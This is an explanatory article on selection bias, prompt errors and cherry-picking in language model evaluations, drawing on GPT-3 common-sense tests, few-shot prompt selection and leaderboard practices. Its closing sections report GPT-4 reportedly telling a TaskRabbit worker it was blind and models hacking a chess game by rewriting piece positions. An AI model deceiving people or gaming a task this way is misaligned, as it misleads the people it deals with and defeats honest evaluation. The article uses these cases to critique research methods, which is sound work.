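# Selection bias and wrong prompts in language model evaluations

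## What an evaluation claims and how a confound enters

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and it can write an answer, an essay or software by adding one piece at a time. An evaluation is a set of tasks that people give a model to learn about it, such as how well it reasons or how often it makes things up. Developers use the results to advertise their models, buyers to choose between models, and governments to decide what needs regulating.

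An evaluation can mislead even when every number in it is accurate. Selection bias comes from how researchers choose the cases they test, count or show. A wrong-prompt error occurs when the text they send to the model does not fairly test what they claim. Following a single question from its selection to the final percentage makes both problems easier to see.

### From one question to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model does everyday arithmetic and writes the question "Pens cost 2 euros for three. How much do twelve pens cost?" The question and the rule for marking the answer (8 euros) together make up an item. Nobody can test every question of this kind, so the researcher must pick some, and how they pick them limits what the score can represent.

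The item then goes into a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Besides the question, a prompt may include system instructions (standing orders such as "reply with a number only"), formatting, and few-shot examples, which are solved questions of the same kind placed before the real one. A prompt with no solved examples is called "zero-shot".

What the prompt should look like depends on the model. A base model has had training only in continuing text. Given the pens question and nothing else, it may well carry on with a second question about pencils, since that is how exercise sheets continue. A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further to act as an assistant. Software wraps each message to a chat model in a chat template, a set of markers from which the model can tell who is speaking. Mistakes here are hard to notice. The International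 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), lists misconfigured chat templates among the faults that can change a model's behaviour without showing clearly in the overall results. (The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

The model now writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the software draws the next token according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most likely token. At higher values other tokens come up more often, so the same prompt can yield "8 euros" on one run and "6 euros" on the next. The International Network notes that even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, because of effects such as the way a provider's servers batch requests.

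Some tests use the probabilities a model assigns to candidate answers instead of having it write one. For a question $x$, the software computes $\log P(y|x)$ for each candidate answer $y$ by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, then picks the candidate with the highest total. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, so outside evaluators have to use written answers.

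A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns the answer into a mark. Grading is difficult because the same answer can be worded in different ways. A program that searches for "8" will miss "eight euros", and Biderman and colleagues observe that the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by restricting the possible answers. Human graders are slow and expensive. When a model grades the answers, the International Network advises evaluators to compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.

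The last step is to combine the runs into a score. If the model answers the pens question correctly in three runs out of ten, its mean score on the item is 0.3. Under "pass@10", a rule that counts an item as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, the same runs score 1. Under a rule that requires most attempts to succeed, they score 0. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "score" cannot tell which rule the researcher used. A reader can check what happened in each run by looking at its transcript, the full record of the text sent, the text returned and any use of tools.

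### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use scores and transcripts to support claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that a behaviour can occur. One genuine transcript is enough to show this, however long the researcher searched for it, as long as the prompt did not give the model the answer.

A claim about how often something occurs needs a denominator, which is the total number of cases considered, and a way of choosing those cases that doesn't depend on how they turned out. It also needs stated conditions, since a rate measured with one prompt at one temperature may not hold in other settings. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) calls this question of whether a result carries over external validity, and distinguishes it from construct validity, which is whether the test measures the intended property at all. The pens question, for example, might measure reading as much as arithmetic.

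The hardest claim to support is that a model lacks a capability. A single success refutes it, and repeated failures may only reflect how the researchers prompted the model. The International Network discusses this problem in terms of elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. Testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about how it would perform with a suitable one.

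Researchers often make such sweeping claims. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for academic papers that evaluate language models and found 18,574 that met their criteria. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a class, although each study tested particular models in particular configurations. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that reasoning was on or off. In their view, a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. They did not rerun any of the studies, so their figures don't show how many of the conclusions are false.

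### Capability and behaviour

Claims that a model lacks a capability are hard to support because a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a given prompt. This distinction is central to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), which responds to a popular reading of a study in which a newer version of GPT-4 did worse at tasks including identifying prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive stage that produces the base model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that developers regularly repeat afterwards, mostly shapes behaviour, and can draw out a capability or suppress it. A lower score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model can still do the task but the old prompt no longer works.

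That picture of training describes the models of 2023, but the distinction does not depend on it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (manifesting it successfully), and concludes that failure alone does not show that the competence is missing.

Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a model released in 2022, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. When the prompt listed the options by letter and the model had to pick a letter, it scored 26.5%, about what random guessing would get. When the software instead compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, the model scored 72.4%. The researchers read its completions on similar tests and traced the chance-level scores to a failure to follow the lettered format. Someone who ran only the lettered version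 could have concluded that the model could not answer school science questions.

Recent evidence of the same gap is weaker. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that three models produced content it calls "non-causal solution frames" in 80–87% of trials when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The paper uses this to argue that models can produce material they do not express under standard prompts. But the researchers ran only 30 such trials per model and added them after the fact without preregistration, so the result is better evidence that the capability exists than of how strong it is.

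Someone can always excuse a failure by supposing that a better prompt would have worked, so a claim that a model lacks a capability stays provisional, though it can become reasonable. Researchers who have tried several formats, supplied worked examples, let the model reason at length and read the failed transcripts have a far better case than researchers who have tried only one prompt. After that, it is up to anyone who still believes the model has the capability to produce a prompt that brings it out.

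### Confounds, and why more data does not remove them

A confound is a feature of the study, other than the property claimed, that could have produced the result. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) gave fourteen models composite scores for "epistemic honesty" from 0.31 to 0.81, but the higher-scoring models might simply have been more capable. The researchers therefore asked each model 259 questions whose answers were in a document supplied with them. Pooled accuracy was 99.2% and no model made more than five errors, so differences in this basic ability could not explain the spread in honesty scores. The researchers add that a harder test, one that did separate the models, might well correlate with honesty, so capability could still be a confound.

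Selection bias is a systematic error that arises because whether a case is tested, counted or shown depends on its outcome or on something related to that outcome. For example, someone makes this error if they ask a model fifty riddles, post only the four it failed and write that it cannot do riddles.

A wrong-prompt error is a mismatch between the prompt sent and the prompt that the study's claim requires. For example, a bug in the researcher's script might delete the words "for three" from the pens question. The model would then reply "24 euros", which is right for the text it received, but the grader would mark it wrong. Differences between prompts that are all acceptable tests of the same claim are a separate issue, called prompt sensitivity.

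Neither error is random, and this is why a bigger study does not cure them. Random error has two main sources here: the model may answer differently on a rerun, and a different draw of questions would have given a different score. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that with temperature sampling a model can differ from itself between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. For the draw of questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the items as a random sample from a much larger imagined population. If the items are independent and each is marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from the population value, is roughly

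$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of items. A hundred times as many items makes it ten times smaller. But the formula assumes a fair draw and the right prompt. If the procedure is off by a fixed amount $b$, the expected squared error of the score is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, with $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single mark. Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

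In an invented example, half the questions in a field are easy for a model, which gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, at 30%, so its true accuracy is 60%. A researcher tries every question once, keeps the ones the model got wrong because they look more interesting, and reports the score from a second run on those. The first run keeps a tenth of the easy questions and seven tenths of the hard ones, so hard questions make up seven eighths of the test and the expected score is 37.5%. With 16 questions, a 95% interval around that score runs from about 14% to 61%, which barely includes the true accuracy. With 1,600, it runs from 35% to 40%, so the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Adding items doesn't fix the faulty script's error either, since each one passes through the same bug.

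### Faults that look similar

Contamination means that test material was in the model's training data. Researchers can draw their items fairly, send the right prompt and still get an inflated score, because the model may be recalling answers. In the slides of a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) cited as evidence of contamination GPT-4's perfect score on a coding benchmark's problems from before 5 September 2021 and its score of zero on later ones.

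In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, by training it on test items from 15 subjects of MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. When they then showed the model only the answer options, without the questions, its accuracy on those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. On 15 subjects left out of the training, it rose from 27.7% to 36.5%. One remedy is to keep the test secret. NIST, the American standards agency, has launched an evaluation programme that gives models no advance access to its test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

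Grader error occurs when the grader rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one, which can happen even when the items and the prompt are sound. In the GPT-4 study that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, the researchers checked whether a reply would run directly as a program, but not whether the code was correct. The newer version of GPT-4 lost marks for adding ordinary text around its code.

In work on multiple-choice tests, "selection bias" often has another meaning: a model's tendency to pick certain answer options regardless of their content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the term this way in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, as do Cao and colleagues. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer on MMLU to option A, llama-30B's score rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. When they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41.2%. They attributed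 much of the effect to the option letters, because removing the letters sharply reduced the imbalance in most of their tests, while shuffling them changed little.

The preference has weakened since then but not disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers in the same way and found gaps between the best and worst positions of up to 56.9 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For GPT-5.2, the gap was between 2.2 and 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but reached 20.8 points in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering were barely affected. Li and colleagues call the model's preference "position bias", which avoids confusion with selection bias in the statistical sense, a fault in how researchers choose their cases. The preference distorts a score when the correct answers appear more often in some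 positions than in others, and researchers can prevent this by spreading them evenly.

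## The GPT-3 common-sense tests of 2020, where both problems were argued over

In the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI described GPT-3, a base model, people were arguing over how much it understood. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that its fluent prose hid a poor grasp of everyday life. They wrote short, unfinished scenes and looked at how GPT-3 continued them. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests.

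*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 graded tests: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, which were nearly right or only just possible. The tests used only about 80 different prompts, because Summers-Stay ran nearly every one twice, once at temperature zero and once at looser settings he preferred, with a temperature of 0.7. One prompt describes six frogs on a log, has two leave and three join, and stops just before the total. GPT-3 correctly wrote "seven". In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and the text stops at "you will have to". At temperature zero, GPT-3's continuation was to remove the door and saw it in half.

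The list accompanied *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article for general readers in which Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". The article prints six examples, all failures, and links to the full list. For two of the six, the list also includes a run of the same prompt that Marcus and Davis marked as a success. One is the table problem, where GPT-3's successful answer, at the looser settings, was to take the table apart. The other is a scene about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 continued it acceptably at temperature zero, but the article prints the looser run, which changes subject to the founding of a cremation association.

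### The prompts that left no record

Marcus and Davis had tried their candidate prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of them. This is selection bias in the strict sense, because whether a prompt was included in the test depended on how a closely related system had answered it.

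A blogger who reviewed the list objected that there might have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose GPT-3 would succeed on 45% of the 80 prompts the authors kept and on 80% of those they dropped. The published list would be the same whether they dropped 20 prompts or 800, but GPT-3's success rate over all the candidates would be 52% in the first case and 77% in the second.

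The blogger also pointed out that if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had behaved identically, every test on the list would have been a failure. The number of successes therefore depends partly on how the two systems differed, which has nothing to do with common sense.

Marcus and Davis had disclosed the filter themselves in the introduction to their list. There they also said that they designed the prompts to be difficult, called the totals "essentially meaningless", and firmly discouraged anyone from using the set as a benchmark. They published every test they ran on GPT-3 itself, including the ones they repeated because of typing errors. In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), Marcus added that with borrowed access to GPT-3, the best they could form was "a pretty good hunch". He argued that what mattered was whether other people found the same kinds of failure, and he cited several who had.

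This is a good answer to any charge of concealment, and few critics of language models at the time published so much material for readers to criticise. But the denominator is still missing. The magazine article also never mentions AI Dungeon, and it describes the linked list as complete.

This damages some of the article's claims more than others. Six genuine failures are enough to show that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes about ordinary life. But calling it unreliable is a claim about how often it makes them, so the filter matters a great deal. The article goes further and says that GPT-3 has no sense of how words relate to the world, and whether the failures support this depends on whether the prompts were a fair test of that ability.

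### Story openings marked as exam questions

The blogger also objected that many of the prompts read like the opening of a story, but that Marcus and Davis marked them as if only one continuation made sense. In one prompt, a diner has no spoon and tries to drink cold tomato soup with a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, this doesn't work and "you" have to ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody in a restaurant does that. The blogger replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, so an equally odd continuation was arguably the right one.

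In another scene, someone with a cold drinks cranberry juice that has a little grape juice in it. In one of GPT-3's continuations, the drinker stops when he sees the look on his brother's face. Marcus and Davis also marked this as a failure because the brother had no reason to look concerned, though a novelist could supply the reason in the next sentence.

If the objection is right, these items contain a wrong-prompt error. The claim is about whether GPT-3 understands the physical and social world, but the prompt leads a text-continuing model to produce a plausible next piece of fiction, and people in plausible fiction often behave strangely. The objection doesn't cover the whole list, because the question about the frogs has one right answer even in a story. In another prompt, the narrator's clothes are still at the dry cleaner's, and GPT-3 completed the question of where they are with "I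 have a lot of clothes."

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a newer version of GPT-3 on some prompts that Marcus had written for its predecessor, GPT-2, and tried changing the format. One prompt began "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Spanish". Marcus had wanted "English", because Trenton is in New Jersey. Alexander argued that Americans don't tell each other that they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" was the better guess. When he instead asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model wrote "English". These are single runs on a later model, so they show how the format can cause a failure but not how many of the 2020 failures it caused.

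Marcus and Davis anticipated this argument. They report in the article that GPT-3 gets the grape juice problem right if the prompt first explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offers "dangerous" and "safe" as options. They reply that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a strong reason not to trust GPT-3 for advice, but weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The one correct answer doesn't settle whether GPT-3 has the knowledge either, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

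Enthusiasts could take the opposite view too far. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post that compares story openings written from different prompts, argued that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work, which would excuse every failure.

*Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) includes tests that Davis ran in response to Joscha Bach's complaint on Twitter that it was unfair to test GPT-3 without a context telling it to give correct answers. In one, Davis listed the members of two clubs and asked who belonged to the second but not the first. The right answer was Bob and Carol, but GPT-3 named only Carol. The prompt was clearly a question, not the opening of a story. Davis describes the collection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says that he left out about ten runs of another item that GPT-3 got right. The collection is therefore fair evidence that some failures persist when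 the question is clear, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

### Typing errors and sampling settings

Some of the 2020 prompts also contained mistakes. The first version of the grape juice scene left out the word "juice" after "cranberry". The authors noticed, ran the corrected prompt and published both versions. They did the same with two other mistakes, and reworded one prompt because they thought its ending, "He will make you", might be unfairly hard to continue. The table shows their marks, with the temperature-zero run first.

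| Problem with the prompt | Marks before the change | Marks after the change |
|---|---|---|
| "juice" missing after "cranberry" | failure, failure | failure, failure |
| "days" typed as "davs" in a scene about an exam | success, failure | success, failure |
| stray space at the end of a sum about jurors (temperature zero only) | failure | success |
| ending "He will make you" in a scene about a present | failure, success | failure, failure |

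Only the invisible stray space made a clear difference. GPT-3 lost track of the jurors when the prompt included the space, but correctly subtracted 38 from 60 when it was removed. Marcus and Davis attribute this to the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. In the last row, a prompt did worse after they tried to make it fairer, although at a temperature of 0.7 that may be chance. On this evidence, typing mistakes explain few of the 70 failures.

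A commenter in an online discussion of GPT-3 argued that bad prompting distorts results far more than cherry-picking does. By the commenter's figures, showing only the best samples can make an output that appears once in a hundred tries look typical. A bad prompt with bad sampling settings can make an output that would appear nearly every time appear only once in billions of tries, or even less often. These figures are illustrative, and the commenter did not measure them.

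The reasoning behind them is sound, though limited. Someone who selects outputs can only choose among those the model produces, whereas a prompt changes the probability of every possible output. In the extreme case of temperature zero, a model whose most likely next token leads to a wrong answer will go wrong on every run, even if it would nearly always be right under a different procedure, such as sampling several answers and keeping the most probable.

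The 2020 list allows a rough check, because it gives the settings for every run. The authors marked 48 of 82 runs (59%) as successes at temperature zero, and 23 of 75 (31%) at the looser settings. Eighteen prompts succeeded at temperature zero and failed at the looser settings, and only four did the reverse. So the settings mattered a great deal, but in this set temperature zero helped. The marking explains part of the difference, because at the looser settings GPT-3 often began sensibly and then drifted, and the authors could fail a run for a meaningless second sentence. The success rates also differ by a factor of about two, far less than a factor of billions.

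### The reruns of 2022

In *My Bet*, Alexander mainly argued that larger models soon solve the problems that critics show smaller ones failing. He tested the newer GPT-3 on the six failures printed in the magazine article. It got four right. He gave half credit for a fifth, in which a lawyer considers wearing a bathing suit to court, and none for the sixth.

Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning the whole set, which had 80 examples after they removed duplicates. They marked 40 as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed, a success rate of 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. They agreed that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers, but its answers to some items had got worse. For example, GPT-3 now put five frogs on the log instead of seven. Alexander could not have found a case like this because he tested only items that the old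 model had failed, which Davis and Marcus called "tipping the scales".

The statistical name for the problem is regression to the mean. When a result depends partly on chance, cases chosen for an extreme result will on average be less extreme the next time. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half the items in a test and 80% of the time on the other half. On a first run it fails 80% of the hard items and 20% of the easy ones, so four fifths of its failures are hard items and one fifth are easy ones that it happened to get wrong. If the same model then tries only the failed items again, its expected success rate is

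$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

Someone who retests only the items the model failed the first time will see their score rise from 0% to 32%, although the model has not changed. They won't see that the score on the items it first got right falls from 100% to 68%, which leaves the score on the full set at 50%.

With these invented rates, an unchanged model would get about two of six failed items right on a second try, and four or more about 9% of the time. Alexander's result is therefore better than regression to the mean alone would usually produce, but six items are too few to establish much. The 2020 list also shows that two of his four corrected failures, the table and the lemonade, were prompts the old model had already answered acceptably in its other run. When Davis and Marcus ran the six items themselves, they marked three as successes.

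Their comparison probably understates the improvement. The 45% for 2020 combines results from two settings, while in 2022 they used only one, with a temperature of 0.7. The closest match in the 2020 data is the 31% at the looser settings, which would make the gain 19 points instead of 5. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the other sampling settings differed and they marked the answers themselves, knowing which model had produced them.

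By 2022 the prompts had been public for two years, which added a further complication. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post from that March, had already retried some of them. Marcus noted that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside the company could rule out that the data now included his examples. Alexander had checked the GPT-2 prompts by trying similar examples of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand.

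The argument resumed with GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, so the set again contained only earlier failures. In the comments, one reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on those exact questions. Another had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

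## Choosing which examples and runs to show

Marcus and Davis dropped prompts before their recorded GPT-3 tests began. Selection can also happen after the runs, when someone decides which ones to show readers. Even if every transcript is genuine and every mark is correct, readers can't tell what the model usually does, because whether a run appears depends on how it turned out.

Showing only the examples or runs that support a conclusion is commonly called cherry-picking. A company with a product to sell has reason to show successes, and a critic has reason to show failures. If a model answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, the company has 9,500 successes to choose from and the critic has 500 failures. Someone can also reroll, which means sending the same prompt repeatedly until the model gives a striking answer, then posting only that one. Researchers who report scores instead of transcripts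 do something similar when they try several prompts, or several versions of a model, and publish the best result.

### What one example can support

A much-quoted example comes from the system card for GPT-4, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. In a test, GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), and told the worker that it was blind. Suppose someone concludes from this that AI models tend to deceive people to get what they want. The argument needs five premises:

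- The transcript is genuine and complete.
- What the model wrote is an instance of deception.
- The deception came from the model, and the prompt or the researcher did not supply it.
- The model usually responds to this prompt in this way.
- The prompt resembles the situations that the conclusion is about.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out facts that people seldom mention when they retell the story of a model lying to a TaskRabbit worker. The researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher hinted that the model should lie.

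With a full transcript, a reader could check whether the model deceived someone and whether the prompt had encouraged it to. If the model did so without encouragement, that one example would show that GPT-4 can deceive a person, but not how often it does.

An example of failure is weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than an example of success is that it can, because another fair prompt might have produced a success. GPT-NeoX-20B, for instance, scored very differently in two question formats.

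### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If a model produces some answer with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing the answer at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every try misses. For an answer that appears 1% of the time, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one. After 300 tries the chance is 95%. The formula works equally well for failures. Someone who puts a question to a model that gets it right 99% of the time also has a 63% chance of collecting a wrong answer within 100 tries.

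A reader who doesn't know $k$ therefore learns very little about $p$. Suppose a blogger is willing to reroll up to 1,000 times. If the model gives the striking answer half the time, the blogger will certainly have something to post. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, the chance of finding one is still above 99.99%. The post looks the same in both cases. If the blogger had instead committed to posting the result of a single run, whatever it was, a striking answer would have been fifty times as likely at the 50% rate as at the 1% rate, so seeing one would have been real evidence about $p$.

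Independence is a fair assumption when the same prompt goes to the same model with random sampling and no memory of earlier tries. It fails at temperature zero, where a hundred reruns are close to one run repeated. It also fails if $p$ is an average over prompts that behave differently. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always produces the answer and the rest never do. The average rate is 1%, but someone who picks a prompt at random and reruns it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, not 63%. Trying 100 randomly chosen prompts once each would raise the chance to about 63%. This is one reason it helps to vary the wording as well as rerunning the prompt, as people who search for striking outputs usually do.

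The same formula limits what repeated failure can show. If a model fails 100 times out of 100 on one prompt, a success rate above about 3% is implausible, because 100 straight failures would then happen less than 5% of the time. But this limit applies only to that prompt with those settings. Another thousand failures would lower it to about 0.3%, but still wouldn't show what the model does with a different prompt.

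### The best of several scores

Choosing among scores is harder to notice than choosing among transcripts, because each score already summarises hundreds of answers and looks like a fair sample. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%. The developer tests each on its own random draw of 500 items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

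or about 2 percentage points, so the ten scores will scatter around 70% by luck alone. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The developer who publishes only the winner should therefore expect to report about 73%, although no version is better than 70%. The table gives the expected result for other numbers of versions.

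| Equally good versions tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1% |

Most of the inflation comes from the first ten versions, and going from ten to a hundred adds only another 2 points. Unlike biases that stay fixed as a test grows, this inflation shrinks with more items, because the developer is selecting on random error. With 50,000 items per version, the score of the best of ten would be inflated by only 0.3 points.

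The calculation assumes that the errors in the ten scores are independent, but developers usually test every version on the same items. If those items happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and this shared error doesn't add to the inflation from picking the highest. When the correlation between any two scores is $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the correlation can be high. At 0.8, the inflation for ten versions falls from about 3 points to 1.4. The shared error still affects the published score, but it is ordinary random error, as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

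The versions may also really differ. Suppose their true accuracies vary as much as luck makes their scores vary. If the errors are independent, the winner of ten will on average score about 4.5 points above the family's average, and half of that lead will be real and half luck. Someone who retests only the winner on new items should expect its score to fall by the half that was luck.

### Prompts chosen with extra examples

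The same thing happened with prompts in early work on few-shot learning. GPT-3 was appealing partly because it needed only a handful of solved examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) objected that researchers had often used many more labelled examples behind the scenes to decide how to word the prompt. Perez and his colleagues found one case, OpenAI's image classifier CLIP, by reading its code. CLIP's developers reported "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after tuning prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers put the gain from tuning prompts at 5%.

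Perez and colleagues tested how well prompt selection works without the extra data. They used nine models, from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 41 kinds of factual question, such as completing "The birthplace of Dante was". For each kind, they had up to 16 candidate wordings and only five solved examples. One of their methods, cross-validation, hides each example in turn, measures the probability the model gives to its answer when prompted with the other four, and picks the wording that does best overall.

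Wordings chosen in this way scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best wording. They did better than a random pick, but closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Using up to 40 examples on the smaller models brought no consistent improvement.

Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated what models could learn from a few examples. The size of the overestimate is less certain, because they identified the best wording by its accuracy on the test questions. Some of the 5 to 7 points is probably due to chance, though the worst wordings did so much worse than average that chance can't explain all the differences between wordings.

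Perez and colleagues also checked whether selection could change a ranking. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a model on 32 examples, had a published average of 77.3 on eight language tasks, ahead of two earlier methods at 76.8 and 74.1. Its developers had chosen some of its settings using additional labelled data. When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings using only the 32 examples, the average fell to about 73, below both earlier methods. They did not rerun the earlier methods under the same rule, so this doesn't prove that ADAPET was the worst of the three, but its lead may have come from the extra data.

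Searching for the best prompt is a legitimate part of elicitation. But it is a mistake to use thousands of labelled examples in the search and then describe the result as learning from five, or to report the best prompt's score on the same items used to select it.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Developers advertise their models' high rankings on its leaderboard.

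Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. They identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

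To measure the effect of choosing which score to show, the researchers behind "The Leaderboard Illusion" submitted the same Cohere model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated how far the best score would rise as a developer tested more versions. A summary in the paper puts the rise at about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text puts it at about 50 points for twenty.

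Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if capacity allowed. It argued that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions varied, which did not come from Arena's data. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that the difference between the two identical copies was noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped.

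Arena is right about the simulation. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a gain of 50 points from twenty versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires 65. If the versions differ that much in quality, much of the gain is real, and Arena can fairly say that a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model.

Its answer about the identical copies is weaker, because they were the same model and nobody had to show that they differed. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, and a developer who can submit twice and keep the higher score gains from that noise. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the expected gain from submitting two identical copies is about 6 points.

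New votes correct the winner's luck, but how fast depends on whether the operators pool them with the old votes. If they do, an 11-point inflation built up over 3,000 votes would still be nearly 7 points after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 point after 27,000. If they discard the old votes, the inflation disappears at once. In their reply, the operators promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

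Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions anonymously and receive the results in private. When one of them is released, its score counts as preliminary until it has enough new votes, though the policy gives no number. This corrects much of the inflation in the winner's score, but it doesn't show readers how many versions lost. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish that number permanently and to cap private versions, suggesting a limit of three at a time.

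### Striking examples in safety research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote about anecdotes because of their role in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new, although nobody had counted how often she combined signs in ways that meant nothing. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking repeatedly for an orange. When Terrace reviewed the tapes, he found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it.

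Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research had by 2025 begun to repeat this mistake. They acknowledge that most of the papers reported rates and many published their code and transcripts, but find that the discussion often centred on a few startling excerpts. One study, for example, reported that models like OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" cheated at chess by hacking the game. According to Summerfield and colleagues, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, a difference that a single transcript from each model would have hidden.

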